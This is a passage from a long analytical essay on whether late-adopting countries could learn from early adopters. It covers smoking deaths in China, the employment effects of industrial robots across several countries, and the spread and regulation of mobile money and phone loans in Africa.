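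The long delay between smoking and death helped the forecasters most. It makes the harm much easier to forecast, though it gives the follower country no extra warning time. The Chinese men who would die from smoking in the 2020s were already smoking in 1998, so the forecasters only had to count them and apply a risk already measured in other countries. They did not have to predict who would take up smoking, and where they tried to, in Africa and among women, they failed. When asked in 1998 whether young Chinese women would start smoking as Western women had, the CTSU researchers said they had "no idea".

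### Whether countries used the time

China had decades of warning about smoking. Britain's Royal College of Physicians reported on its dangers in 1962 and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964, while Chinese men did not reach an average of 10 cigarettes a day until 1992. Yet in a 1996 national survey, 60% of Chinese adults did not know that smoking could cause lung cancer, and two-thirds thought it did little or no harm.

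The lead countries also acted slowly, even with evidence from their own hospitals. According to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*, the Federal Trade Commission proposed warnings on cigarette packs and advertisements 11 days after the Surgeon General's report. The next year Congress overrode the proposal with a law that required only a mild caution on packs and nothing on advertisements. No sitting president backed sweeping restrictions on the sale and promotion of tobacco until 1995. *Forty Fatal Years*, by Alberti, Pollock and Bates, describes four decades of government inactivity in Britain after the 1962 report. Even so, British cigarette sales fell from 150 billion in 1965 to 80 billion in 1995, and tobacco deaths in middle age halved.

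Singapore was Lopez and his colleagues' example of a follower that acted early. In the 1970s, when about 42% of its men and 10% of its women smoked, it adopted strict controls borrowed from Europe and North America. Twenty years later, 33% of men and 3% of women smoked, compared with the 60% and 40% implied by the model. That comparison overstates the policy's effect, especially for women, because women's smoking never reached 40% in China either, and it fell tenfold there despite far weaker tobacco control.

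The WHO adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the first public health treaty, in 2003, and it came into force in 2005, 41 years after the Surgeon General's report. Its members agree to ban tobacco advertising, raise taxes, protect people from smoke in public places and stop companies from using misleading terms on packs. Reubi reports that experts and historians say the four-stage model played a decisive part in the treaty's adoption. A treaty lets follower countries adopt in one step policies that the lead countries took decades to work out. This one had 176 member countries within its first decade.

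China joined the WHO tobacco treaty more quickly than it acted on it. A review of tobacco control in China, summarised by the China Kadoorie Biobank, a health study of half a million people, found only small text warnings on packs, loopholes in the advertising rules and almost no nationwide restrictions on smoking. Those warnings are not far ahead of what American law required in 1965. The review also found that 70% of the public, including 65% of smokers, would support picture warnings, so public opposition is not the obstacle.

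It is hard to say how much the treaty has reduced smoking. *Smoking prevalence and attributable disease burden in 195 countries and territories, 1990–2015* calls the growth of tobacco control, especially after the treaty, a major success. The share of people who smoke has fallen worldwide, but it was already falling in rich countries and in Africa before 2003, and these totals don't show how much of the later decline is due to the treaty. Because of population growth, the number of smokers still rose from 0.99 billion in 1990 to 1.14 billion in 2019.

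The choice of measure matters as much as the date, because some measures take much longer to save lives. CTSU expected tobacco to kill 150 million people worldwide between 2000 and 2025, and 300 million between 2025 and 2050. It calculated that if the share of young people who take up smoking halved by 2020, almost none of the deaths in the first period would be prevented, and only 10 to 20 million in the second. If enough adults quit to halve consumption by 2020, 20 to 30 million deaths would be prevented by 2025 and about 150 million between 2025 and 2050. Chinese men who had chosen to quit had little extra risk after ten years, but by 2006 only 9% of men who had ever smoked had done so.

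When success against smoking reduced sales in the lead countries, tobacco companies expanded into Asia, Africa and Latin America, where incomes were rising. The CTSU researchers thought that Western advertising could probably persuade many young Chinese women to smoke, and noted that Chinese law prohibited such advertising. Chen and colleagues report that smoking has since begun to rise among teenage girls in some parts of China. They expect that a rise among women would not cause a large increase in deaths until after 2050.

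## Industrial robots and jobs in different countries

Smoking harms the body in much the same way everywhere, so researchers could use British and American data to forecast smoking deaths among Chinese men. The effect of robots on jobs depends partly on wages, unions, training and trade, which differ from country to country. Economists using similar methods have found that robots reduced employment in the United States and China, increased it in Japan, and moved jobs from factories to services in Germany without changing the total.

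Most of these economists use the definition of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, which says an industrial robot is a machine that works automatically and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. A textile loom doesn't count because it has only one purpose.

### How a robot cuts jobs or adds them

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, treat an industry's work as a long list of tasks. Robots can do a share θ of them, and people do the rest. When better technology raises θ, employment in the industry, L, changes by

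change in ln L = −(change in θ)/(1 − θ) + (1/α)·(change in ln Y) − (σ + 1/α − 1)·(change in ln P)

Here Y is the output of the local economy and P is the price of the industry's product. α is the weight of these tasks in production, as opposed to buildings and other machinery, and σ measures how readily buyers switch to a product when it gets cheaper.

The first term is the loss of work to robots. If robots' share of tasks rises from 20% to 28%, people lose a tenth of their tasks, and employment falls by about 10% if nothing else changes. The second term usually adds jobs, because cheaper production makes the whole economy larger, and a larger economy needs more people for the tasks robots can't do. The third term also adds jobs. The price falls, so the change in ln P is negative, and the industry hires people to meet the extra demand.

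Whether the gains make up for the loss depends largely on how much money the robots save. Suppose a worker does a task for $100. A robot that does it for $95 replaces the worker but barely lowers the product's price. A robot that does it for $30 also replaces the worker, but it makes the product much cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things that people make. In this model, workers are better off with the $30 robot than with the $95 one.

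The effect on jobs may differ in countries that adopt robots later, because the same robot saves less money where wages are lower, and newer robots save more than older ones.

Robots also create some work directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that about two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it.

### Measuring a region's exposure to robots

The IFR surveys robot suppliers every year and reports the number of robots by country and industry, but not by town. Economists therefore estimate how exposed a town is from the industries it had before the robots came:

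exposure = sum over all industries of (the industry's share of local jobs) × (robots the industry added per 1,000 workers)

Acemoglu and Restrepo count only the robots that an industry adds beyond those it would have added just by growing. Suppose that, by this count, carmakers add 40 robots per 1,000 workers and all other industries add none. A town with 10% of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 4 robots per 1,000 workers, and a town with 1% has 0.4. If employment then falls further in the first town than in similar towns with fewer car plants, robots are a likely cause.

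But a carmaker might buy robots because its unions have won higher wages or because it is already in trouble, and then the robots would be blamed for job losses that had another cause. To avoid this, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how many robots each industry added in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them: Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. Problems at American carmakers cannot explain why a Swedish car plant bought robots. The study left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its adoption might not be a good guide to America's.

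The method works only because the industries that adopted robots quickly in Europe also adopted them quickly in the United States. An American official in the 1990s could have used Europe's experience to predict which industries would adopt robots next, but not what would happen to the workers.

### What the studies found

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers. An increase of that size in a zone reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including some in shops, construction and personal services that were lost because people who had lost factory work spent less.

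The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people employed by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, which is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. (If 60% of people work, 1,000 workers belong to a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is 3.3.) The local figures come fairly directly from the data, while the national ones also depend on assumptions about how zones trade with each other. Zones that later had many robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, so they are less likely to have already been in decline.

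*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014 and found no significant effect on total employment. In its fullest estimate, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 0.07%, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points either way. The American local loss of six jobs per 1,000 workers is about 0.6%, well outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

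Robots in Germany did replace factory workers. An earlier version of the study, *German Robots*, put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot. New service jobs, mostly in local firms that serve other businesses, offset the loss.

Japan started using industrial robots earlier than either country. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) used data on robot prices to study Japanese industries from 1978 to 2017. Industries use robots for different tasks, such as welding or assembly, and prices fell faster for some tasks than for others. Industries whose robots became cheaper bought more of them and also hired more people, because they became more productive and expanded. When lower prices led an industry to use 1% more robots, its employment rose by 0.28%, according to a summary of the paper's 2020 version by the think tank ITIF (2021).

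An industry may grow by taking customers from other industries, so that figure could overstate the gain for Japan as a whole. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied the American method to Japanese regions and found no clear link between robots and total employment. They found a positive link with manufacturing jobs, the opposite of the American result.

*How Do Workers Adjust to Robots* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) followed the same households in China over time. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, roughly the typical difference between workers, reduced employment by 7%, hourly earnings by 8% and labour force participation by 1%. The study measured exposure in different units from Acemoglu and Restrepo, so we can compare the direction of the two results but not their size.

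*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) covered 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It compared industries whose tasks had suited robots before robots were common with other industries. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5% over the 14 years. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but they did reduce the employment of low-skilled workers.

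| Place | What the researchers compared | Effect of robots on employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 | 722 local labour markets | Down 0.39 points locally and 0.2 nationally for one more robot per 1,000 workers |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | 402 local labour markets | No significant change in total; factory jobs down, service jobs up |
| Japan, 1978–2017 | Industries with different robot prices | Up 0.28% for each 1% more robots |
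| China | Households over time | Down 7% for one standard deviation more exposure |
| 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Industries with different tasks | No significant change in total; low-skilled jobs down |

### What a German or Japanese official would have got wrong

Robots had close to zero effect on total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014, but a forecast based on the American result would have predicted a loss of more than 350,000 jobs. Germany added about 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers over that period. It had about 24 million full-time jobs at the start, so that is roughly 110,000 robots, and the American result implies a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot.

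The official would also have prepared to help the wrong people, because an American-style forecast suggests redundancy pay and retraining for middle-aged factory workers. Dauth and colleagues found that most German factory workers in exposed regions kept their jobs and stayed with the same employer for longer than workers elsewhere, so a government that counted redundancies would have seen almost none of the effect. Young people entering the labour market bore most of the loss, because factories hired fewer of them and they started in services instead. More of them went to university and fewer into vocational training.

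A Japanese official would have wrongly expected robots to reduce employment, at least in factories, and might have discouraged robots in industries that were hiring because of them.

German and Japanese officials could not have used the American results as a forecast, because their countries adopted robots before the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo published those results in 2020, about 40 years after Japanese factories began installing robots in large numbers. Their study became the standard reference because they worked out the method first. The results in Germany and Japan were reassuring, and an American official who had relied on them in 1990 would have been surprised by the job losses in the United States.

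Economists offer several explanations for the differences, and union strength has the best evidence. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced workers mainly in regions where unions were weak. Because they compared regions within one country, differences in national law cannot explain the pattern, though regions with weak unions may differ in other ways.

German employers also moved workers into better-paid, less routine jobs instead of dismissing them. This explains why older workers did well, but total employment held up because services grew while factories employed fewer people. In America, services near the affected factories shrank. German services may have done better because factory workers kept their wages and went on spending them, but most of the new service jobs were in firms that sell to other businesses, which weakens this explanation.

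Exports are another plausible explanation, with weaker evidence. A country that sells cars to the whole world can make more of them without saturating its own market, so robots eliminate fewer jobs there. But when Dauth and colleagues controlled for each region's trade with China and Eastern Europe, their estimate hardly changed. That test leaves out Germany's trade with America and the rest of Europe. Germany also makes robots, and according to Acemoglu and Restrepo it exports more than six times as much robot-related equipment per worker as the United States. Robots installed in the United States therefore create some jobs in Germany.

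Ageing countries have fewer middle-aged workers, who do most factory work. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this shortage is the main reason Germany, Japan and South Korea took up robots so quickly. A robot that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work. ITIF reports that the Japanese researchers thought their country's post-war labour shortage might explain the gains there.

All four explanations may be right, but only about four countries have good studies, which is too few to tell how much each explanation matters. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Adachi and his co-authors asked how far the American experience applies to other places and times. They called Japan's case peculiar because the country adopted robots very early and made its own.

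### How often one study predicts the next

In their 2024 meta-analysis, *Will Robots Replace Workers?*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic combined 33 studies of robots and employment. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they found an average effect close to zero. An official who planned for that average would have been about right in Germany but wrong in the United States and China.

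The economist Eva Vivalt measured how common this is in another field. For *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), she collected hundreds of evaluations of development programmes, such as cash transfers and school meals, and tested how well the results of some studies predicted the result of another study of the same kind of programme. In the typical case, the prediction had the right sign about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

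Robots may be a harder case than cash transfers, since the studies differ in method as well as place. But Vivalt also found that predictions improved when she accounted for features of each study, such as whether a government or a charity ran the programme. For robots, the equivalent would be to give more weight to the result from the country that most resembles one's own in its unions, its exports and the age of its workers.

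### How quickly China caught up

China bought most of its robots after the countries above, so it is the best case for testing whether a large follower had time to learn from them. Its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to the IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was more than twice as many as the United States (about 38,500), Japan (36,200), South Korea (30,000) and Germany (fewer than 25,000) combined.

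According to *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), China had 2,027,000 robots working in its factories in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier. The 2024 total was about four and a half times that of Japan, which had the second most.

Whether China has overtaken earlier adopters in robots per manufacturing worker depends on how its workers are counted. In 2024 the International Federation of Robotics reported that China had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 429 in Germany and 419 in Japan. In 2025 it reported 567 for China. In April 2026, after China's statistics bureau updated its labour data, the federation revised the 567 to 166, which moved China from third place worldwide to 22nd. Germany had 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307.

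| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| Germany | 449 | 449 |
| Japan | 446 | 446 |
| China | 567 | 166 |

China's robot density figure was revised, although the number of robots didn't change. People in the industry had to rethink how advanced China was, according to *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026). A forecaster who trusted the old figure would have concluded that China was ahead of Germany and had nothing left to learn from it. Under the new figure, China's density is a little over a third of Germany's.

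China's robot density grew by 17% in 2024, while that of the United States grew by about 4%. At those rates, China would pass the United States around 2029 and Germany, whose density has grown by 5% a year, around 2033. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the IFR expects Chinese installations to keep growing by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, partly because of labour shortages.

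So China still had time to learn from other countries' experience, but the evidence came late. Most of the American robots that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied were in place by 2007. Drafts of their paper circulated from 2017, and it was published in 2020. China had about a million robots by 2021 and two million by the time Giuntella and colleagues published their evidence of Chinese job losses in 2024. Detecting and confirming the effect took at least ten years, longer than the gap between early and late adopters of recent digital technologies.

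A Chinese official who looked abroad in 2010 would also have had to choose a lead country. Japan's experience would have misled the official, even though Japan was the obvious choice as a neighbour, an exporter and the pioneer of factory robots.

### Job losses that arrive before the robots

A country that uses no robots can still lose jobs to robots abroad, just as contractors in Manila can lose work to a chatbot used in London. If a robot in Ohio can assemble car parts for less than a Mexican factory charges, the American company that buys the parts may move the work to the United States.

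Marius Faber tested this in *Robots and Reshoring* (2020). As Dauth and colleagues describe, he adapted the American method to estimate how robots in the United States affected employment in Mexican labour markets. The Mexican areas that depended most on industries where America was installing robots lost jobs as a result, and machine operators with little schooling lost the most. Adriana Kugler and her co-authors used Colombian social security records in *U.S. Robots and Their Impacts in the Tropics* (2020) and found that American robots had also reduced employment and earnings there.

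Mexico had 62 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, about a fifth of the American figure. It is many years behind by the usual measure, but that lag did not protect Mexican workers. Mexico also could not have waited for proof of job losses in the United States, because its own had begun at about the same time.

Robot sales in Europe could have given Mexico an early warning of job losses. European factories adopted robots before American ones, and in the same industries. A Mexican official who knew in 1995 which European industries were buying robots could have guessed which American customers would soon need fewer Mexican workers. For this kind of harm, sales of the technology are a better signal than unemployment in the lead country, because the sales come first.

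However, *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, by Artuç, Bastos and Rijkers, found that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots went on to import more from poorer countries, because they produced more and so needed more materials and parts. Poor countries that sell those inputs may therefore gain from foreign robots, even as those that sell assembly work lose.

Robots are only a recent part of a longer change in manufacturing employment. In the countries that industrialized first, manufacturing's share of jobs rose for decades as incomes grew, then fell once incomes were high. Dani Rodrik showed in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) that the share peaks at a lower level and at lower incomes in countries that industrialized later. Manufacturing's share peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income per person was around $14,000 in 1990 dollars. In India and many countries of sub-Saharan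 Africa, it seems to have peaked at about $700.

Rodrik attributes this to trade as well as labour-saving technology. When factories in rich countries and in Asia became more productive, the world price of manufactured goods fell, and poorer countries that opened to trade had to compete at that price. Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods largely avoided the problem, while Latin America was hit especially hard. A government in Africa or Latin America that expected to follow the British path would have planned for decades of growth in factory jobs that did not happen.

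## Mobile money after Kenya

Unlike cigarettes and robots, which spread first in rich countries, mobile money spread first in a poor one, Kenya. It lets people without a bank account keep money on a phone and send it by text message. *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015) reports that companies launched services in the Philippines and South Africa in late 2004, more than two years before Kenya's M-Pesa, but few people used them. Kenya therefore led in use, though not in launch date, and other countries tried to copy it.

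### How M-Pesa works

Safaricom, Kenya's dominant phone company, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. The phone group Vodafone had developed it with a £1 million British aid grant. The developers expected to offer small loans, but most customers wanted to send money home.

*Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) describes how M-Pesa worked in its early years. Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings to her mother in a distant village. She registers with an identity card at an agent, usually a small shop that also sells groceries or phone credit. She gives the agent cash, and the agent moves the same amount of electronic money into her account for free. She sends the money to her mother's number by text message for a flat fee of 30 shillings. Her mother exchanges it for cash at a nearby agent, for a fee of 1 to 2% of the amount. Safaricom keeps the deposited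 cash in trust accounts at commercial banks.

Before M-Pesa, Kenyans sending money to another household took the cash themselves or gave it to a friend or a bus driver, and a lot of it was stolen. Jack and Suri found that money sent between households travelled 200 km on average, a bus ride that cost about $5, or 375 shillings. An M-Pesa transfer costs about 40 to 50 shillings in total.

By April 2011 there were about 28,000 agents, compared with 1,063 bank branches the year before, and about 70% of adults had an account.

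### What it did for Kenyan households

Jack and Suri surveyed 2,282 households in late 2008 and again about a year later, while the share using M-Pesa rose from 43% to 70%. After a setback such as an illness, a failed harvest or a lost job, non-users cut their consumption by about 7%, while users did not cut theirs measurably. Users were also about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money after a setback, and they received it from more people.

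Users might have coped better anyway because they were richer and better connected, so Jack and Suri also compared households by how many agents had opened nearby, which depended less on the households themselves. They found the same pattern. In data from before 2007, households in places that later gained many agents had coped with setbacks no better than households elsewhere.

Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, repeated the analysis with the original code and again with her own. The results held up with minor differences, though she could not reproduce a few tables because the data were unavailable.

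The claim that made M-Pesa famous came later. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack (2016) estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty, and moved 185,000 women into business or retail as their main work. They compared the living standards in 2014 of households in the same district that had gained many or few agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010. Each extra agent was associated with 1.2% more consumption per person, and 3.1% more in households headed by women.

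These numbers are less secure than the risk-sharing result. Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, notes that 64.5% of the households first surveyed were urban, more than double the national share, and that the survey left out places with no agent in 2008, so extrapolating from it to the whole country is doubtful. When Suri and Jack looked at growth in consumption since 2008, instead of its level in 2014, they found no overall effect. Households headed by women gained, and those headed by men lost slightly. Gubbins suggests that M-Pesa may partly have moved money from households headed by men to those headed by women, which would make sense for a service people use to send money to relatives.

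Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, argue that the study ignores how often small businesses fail, citing a Kenyan survey in which almost 46% closed within a year. But the study measured consumption at least four years after the agents arrived, so the figures should already include the losses from many failed businesses. Their point about displacement is stronger. If a woman opens a stall and takes customers from a neighbour who has fewer agents nearby, the comparison counts both her gain and the neighbour's loss as a benefit of M-Pesa. They also object that the study leaves out debt, which became the main worry about mobile money in Kenya.

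### Whether the benefits appeared elsewhere

In 2016 Suri said she and Jack planned similar studies in Pakistan, Tanzania and Uganda to check whether the gains were limited to Kenya (*Mobile money access lifted two percent of Kenyan households*, 2016). Other researchers have since partly answered that question.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in 102 Mozambican villages with no formal financial services, reported in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* (Batista and Vicente, 2021). In half of the villages, the research team recruited and trained an agent, explained the service at meetings and plays, and gave people trial money to practise with. In the first year, 76% of the people they tracked in those villages used the service. A major flood hit the area about six months after the launch. Families in the villages with mobile money went hungry less often, and they kept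 up their consumption better after the flood and after private setbacks because relatives sent them more money. Batista and Vicente also cite a 2018 study by Emma Riley, who found similar protection against bad weather among rural households in Tanzania.

Mobile money therefore protected households against setbacks in both countries, but its other effects differed. Savings rose in Kenya and stayed the same in Mozambique. Kenyan women moved from farming into business, while in Mozambique more people left the villages, and those who stayed did less farming and investing. Batista and Vicente argue that moving to the city is less risky for a family if the migrant can send money home quickly. An official in Mozambique who relied on the Kenyan studies would have expected more village shops and would not have anticipated the rise in migration.

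The evidence from Uganda is harder to use. *Mobile Money, Remittances and Rural Household Welfare* (2014) followed 907 households between 2009 and 2012 and linked mobile money to a 69% rise in consumption per person. That is so much larger than the Kenyan estimates that users were probably getting richer for other reasons too.

A later trial in northern Uganda placed mobile money agents at random, but two accounts of it differ. *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households* (Wieser, Bruhn and colleagues, 2019) reports 329 areas with a new agent and 329 without, and little effect, which it attributes to people making few transactions. Two months later, Bruhn and Wieser (2019) reported 168 areas with an agent and 163 without, and large gains in the more remote ones, where the share of households with very low food security fell from 62.9% to 47.2%. Little effect overall could be compatible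 with large gains in remote places, but that would not explain the different numbers of areas. Neither account is strong evidence that the Kenyan benefits did or did not transfer.

### Why it took off in some countries and failed in others

A money transfer service is useless to its first customer, who has nobody to send money to. Customers also won't join until shops sign up as agents, which shops won't do until there are customers. Evans and Pirchio call the point at which growth becomes self-sustaining "critical mass". A service grows very fast once it reaches that point, but otherwise it loses its early users and declines.

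The study covered 22 developing countries, picked to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. By early 2015, mobile money had grown explosively in eight, grown weakly in three and failed in eight. For the other three, it was too early to say or there was too little information. In the eight successes, mobile money took a median of 17 months to take off.

The years behind Kenya in this table are calculated from their launch dates and take-off times.

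| Country | First launch | Months from launch to take-off | Years behind Kenya's take-off | Could a phone company run the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | March 2007 | 11 | – | Yes |
| Uganda | March 2009 | 10 | 2 | Yes, with a partner bank |
| Tanzania | April 2008 | 36–42 | 3–4 | Yes |
| Zimbabwe | September 2011 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Côte d'Ivoire | December 2008 | 45 | 5 | Yes, in practice with a bank |
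| Burkina Faso | December 2008 | None by 2015 | – | Yes, in practice with a bank |
| Nigeria | February 2011 | None by 2015 | – | No |
| South Africa | November 2004 | None by 2015 | – | No, banks had to lead |

Tanzania launched mobile money a year after Kenya, but use took off there more than three years after Kenya's did, so the launch date was a poor guide to when its effects would arrive. All eight successes took off before Jack and Suri published their first results on household welfare in January 2014. Phone companies and regulators copied M-Pesa because Kenyans were using it, without waiting to learn whether it made Kenyans better off. If it had harmed them, the evidence would have come too late to warn any of these countries.

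Evans and Pirchio attribute most of the difference to regulation. Seven of the eight countries where mobile money succeeded let phone companies or other non-banks run the service, with few restrictions on who could be an agent. Nearly all the countries where it failed required banks to take the lead, and often imposed strict identity checks too. Banks had less reason than phone companies to recruit thousands of village shops to handle tiny payments.

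The argument that light regulation helped mobile money take off has weak points, some of them acknowledged in the paper. The countries where it succeeded were also poorer, with a median income per head of $1,007 against $2,296 where it failed. Poorer people have fewer other ways to send money, and a government with hardly any banks may regulate lightly because it has little to lose. A sample of 22 countries is too small to separate these explanations. By 2015 mobile money had taken off in Côte d'Ivoire but not in Burkina Faso, although both belong to the same West African currency union and had the same rules on electronic money. The Philippines had light rules and an early start, but only 13% of its adults had registered after nine years.

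*Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money* (2009) warned, less than two years after M-Pesa's launch, that other countries might struggle to repeat its success. It stressed that Safaricom could draw on the large sums Kenyans were already sending within the country.

Mobile money launched in South Africa more than two years before it did in Kenya, and South Africa was several times richer. Eight years after that first launch, 7% of South African adults had registered, 0.3% of phone users were active, and there was about one agent for every 10,000 adults, compared with 48 in Kenya. Vodacom, Vodafone's South African subsidiary, introduced M-Pesa with a local bank in 2010 and closed it in 2016. South African rules required banks to lead these services, but people also needed them less because 54% of adults already had a bank account. A forecast of South African adoption based on Kenya's curve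 would have been wrong. Because use in South Africa stayed low, its usage lag behind Kenya grew by almost a year every year.

Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, launched mobile money four years after Kenya, so its central bank could see what had worked. It licensed banks and independent firms but barred phone companies. Two years later there were 19 competing schemes, and 0.3% of phone users were active on them. In 2018 the central bank created a new type of licence that was open to phone companies' subsidiaries, and the two largest phone companies began offering mobile money under it in 2022.

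*The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), published by the phone operators' trade body GSMA, reports that Nigeria went from 83,500 agents in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022, after reforms that opened up agent licensing and encouraged non-banks to enter. Nigeria followed Kenya about a decade later than a forecast based on Uganda or Tanzania would have suggested. Mobile networks were by then reaching countries within a few years of one another, but Nigeria's own rules delayed mobile money, and no record of past adoption lags could have predicted that.

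Evans and Pirchio also concluded that take-off "occurs quickly or not at all". Burkina Faso, one of the eight countries they counted as failures, disproved this in 2025 when it moved into the highest of the GSMA's five categories for how common mobile money is. A country that seems unaffected by a technology after six years may still be affected later.

Mobile money is now widely used, though still concentrated in Africa. Storchi reports that $2.1 trillion moved through 347 services in 102 countries in 2025. People used 593 million accounts in a typical month, out of 2.3 billion registered. East Africa had 193 million of the active accounts and Southern Africa had 5 million. Over a 90-day period, 894 million accounts were active worldwide, up from 134 million ten years earlier.

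### Loans by phone

Banks rarely lend to people who have no collateral or financial records, but M-Pesa gave millions of Kenyans a record of their payments. Lenders can use algorithms to turn this record into a credit score, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa began doing this in November 2012 with M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that customers open on their phones. When a customer asks for a loan, the software checks the score, and the money arrives in the customer's M-Pesa account almost at once. Other lenders soon offered loans through phone apps. Mobile money loans are usually small, and borrowers typically have a month or less to repay.

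Kenya, a country of 50 million people, had more than 15 million M-Shwari accounts by 2019, according to Bateman and colleagues. They describe young people on low incomes borrowing by phone to gamble, then borrowing again to repay, and say Kenya's debt problem was approaching a crisis. They rely mostly on press reports and warnings from financial analysts, which show that some borrowers were harmed but not how many. Suri, Jack and the economist Prashant Bharadwaj compared people whose credit scores just qualified them for an M-Shwari loan with people who just missed out, and found that those who qualified were less likely to cut back on spending after a setback. But M-Shwari is a bank product, and this result may not hold for the lending apps, some of which charged more and shamed late payers by calling their relatives.

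Kenya's parliament gave the central bank power over digital lenders in December 2021, and the central bank issued its regulations in March 2022. They require lenders to hold a licence and tell borrowers the full cost of a loan. They ban threats and stop lenders from contacting the people in a borrower's phone book to collect a debt. Existing lenders had until September 2022 to apply for a licence. By then, the central bank had received 288 applications and approved ten. The regulations do not cover M-Shwari, because the central bank already supervised it as part of a bank.

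Kenya's regulations came more than nine years after the first M-Shwari loan. Analysts took about five years to call openly for action, and the rules followed more than four years later. Similar products reached Tanzania in 2014 and Uganda in 2016, about two and four years after Kenya. A country that waited for analysts to call for action in Kenya would already have had phone loans of its own. If it then took as long as Kenya to write rules, they would have come five years or more after the loans.

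That calculation uses the date when the loans arrived, but debt may only become a national problem when many people borrow. Judged by the number of borrowers, Tanzania has had more time. In 2024, 32% of adults in Kenya borrowed through mobile money, compared with 22% in Uganda and 6% in Tanzania, according to World Bank survey data in Storchi's report. Tanzania's share was down from 11% in 2021. Its mobile money system is as strong as Kenya's, but it has far fewer borrowers, so a forecast of Tanzanian debt based on Kenya's record would so far have been much too high.

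Mobile money also exposes people to fraud, even where few people use it. More than a quarter of the providers in the GSMA's 2025 survey said that fraud by agents or against customers did the most financial damage to the people they serve. Countries have to fit their response to how their people use the service. In Pakistan, most customers used to pay an agent to make the transfer instead of opening an account, and in July 2025 the central bank made biometric checks compulsory for these over-the-counter payments.

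### Whether regulators learned from one another

Financial regulators in developing countries learn from each other through the Alliance for Financial Inclusion. It started in 2008 with money from the Gates Foundation, and its members are mostly central banks, including those of Kenya, Tanzania and Nigeria. They meet in working groups, visit each other, and write common, non-binding guidelines. A regulator can therefore hear about a problem from the official dealing with it, years before an economist publishes a study.

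Regulators did learn from Kenya how to start mobile money. Kenya's central bank let M-Pesa run for six years before it had specific regulations, and Zimbabwe took the same approach, which regulators call "test and learn". But Nigeria's central bank had the same example to follow and kept phone companies out for years. The Kenyan approach also had a drawback, because a regulator that waits to see how a new service develops will respond late if it becomes harmful, as Kenya did with lending apps.

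There is little sign that Kenya's experience led later countries to act sooner on digital credit. The Alliance published a framework for responsible digital credit in 2020, two years before Kenya had rules. Nigeria's consumer protection agency issued interim rules for online lenders in August 2022 and India's central bank issued guidelines that September, both within six months of Kenya's rules. All three countries were probably responding to the same kind of app at the same time. Indonesia had regulated online lenders in 2016, before they caused alarm in Kenya. Tanzania, which had the most reason to watch Kenya, published guidance for digital lenders in August 2024, ten years after phone loans arrived there and more than two years after Kenya's regulations.

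Taxes on mobile money are a clearer test because governments saw the results within months. Tanzania introduced a levy on transfers and withdrawals in July 2021, and Storchi reports that phone companies' data linked it to a marked fall in both. Ghana still introduced a 1.5% tax on electronic transfers in May 2022. Ghanaians made fewer payments by phone or split them up to avoid the tax, which raised far less than the government had first expected. Ghana cut the rate in 2023 and abolished the tax in April 2025. The GSMA's account is not neutral because its members oppose such taxes, but the repeal is a matter of record. Senegal introduced a 0.5% tax on mobile money transfers four months after Ghana's repeal.

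## Social media and its harms across countries

The effects of social media took much longer to measure than those of a tax on mobile money, which governments could see within months. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, but the best study of its effects on early users came out only in 2022. By then more than half of the world's people had a social media account.

### Facebook arrives at American colleges

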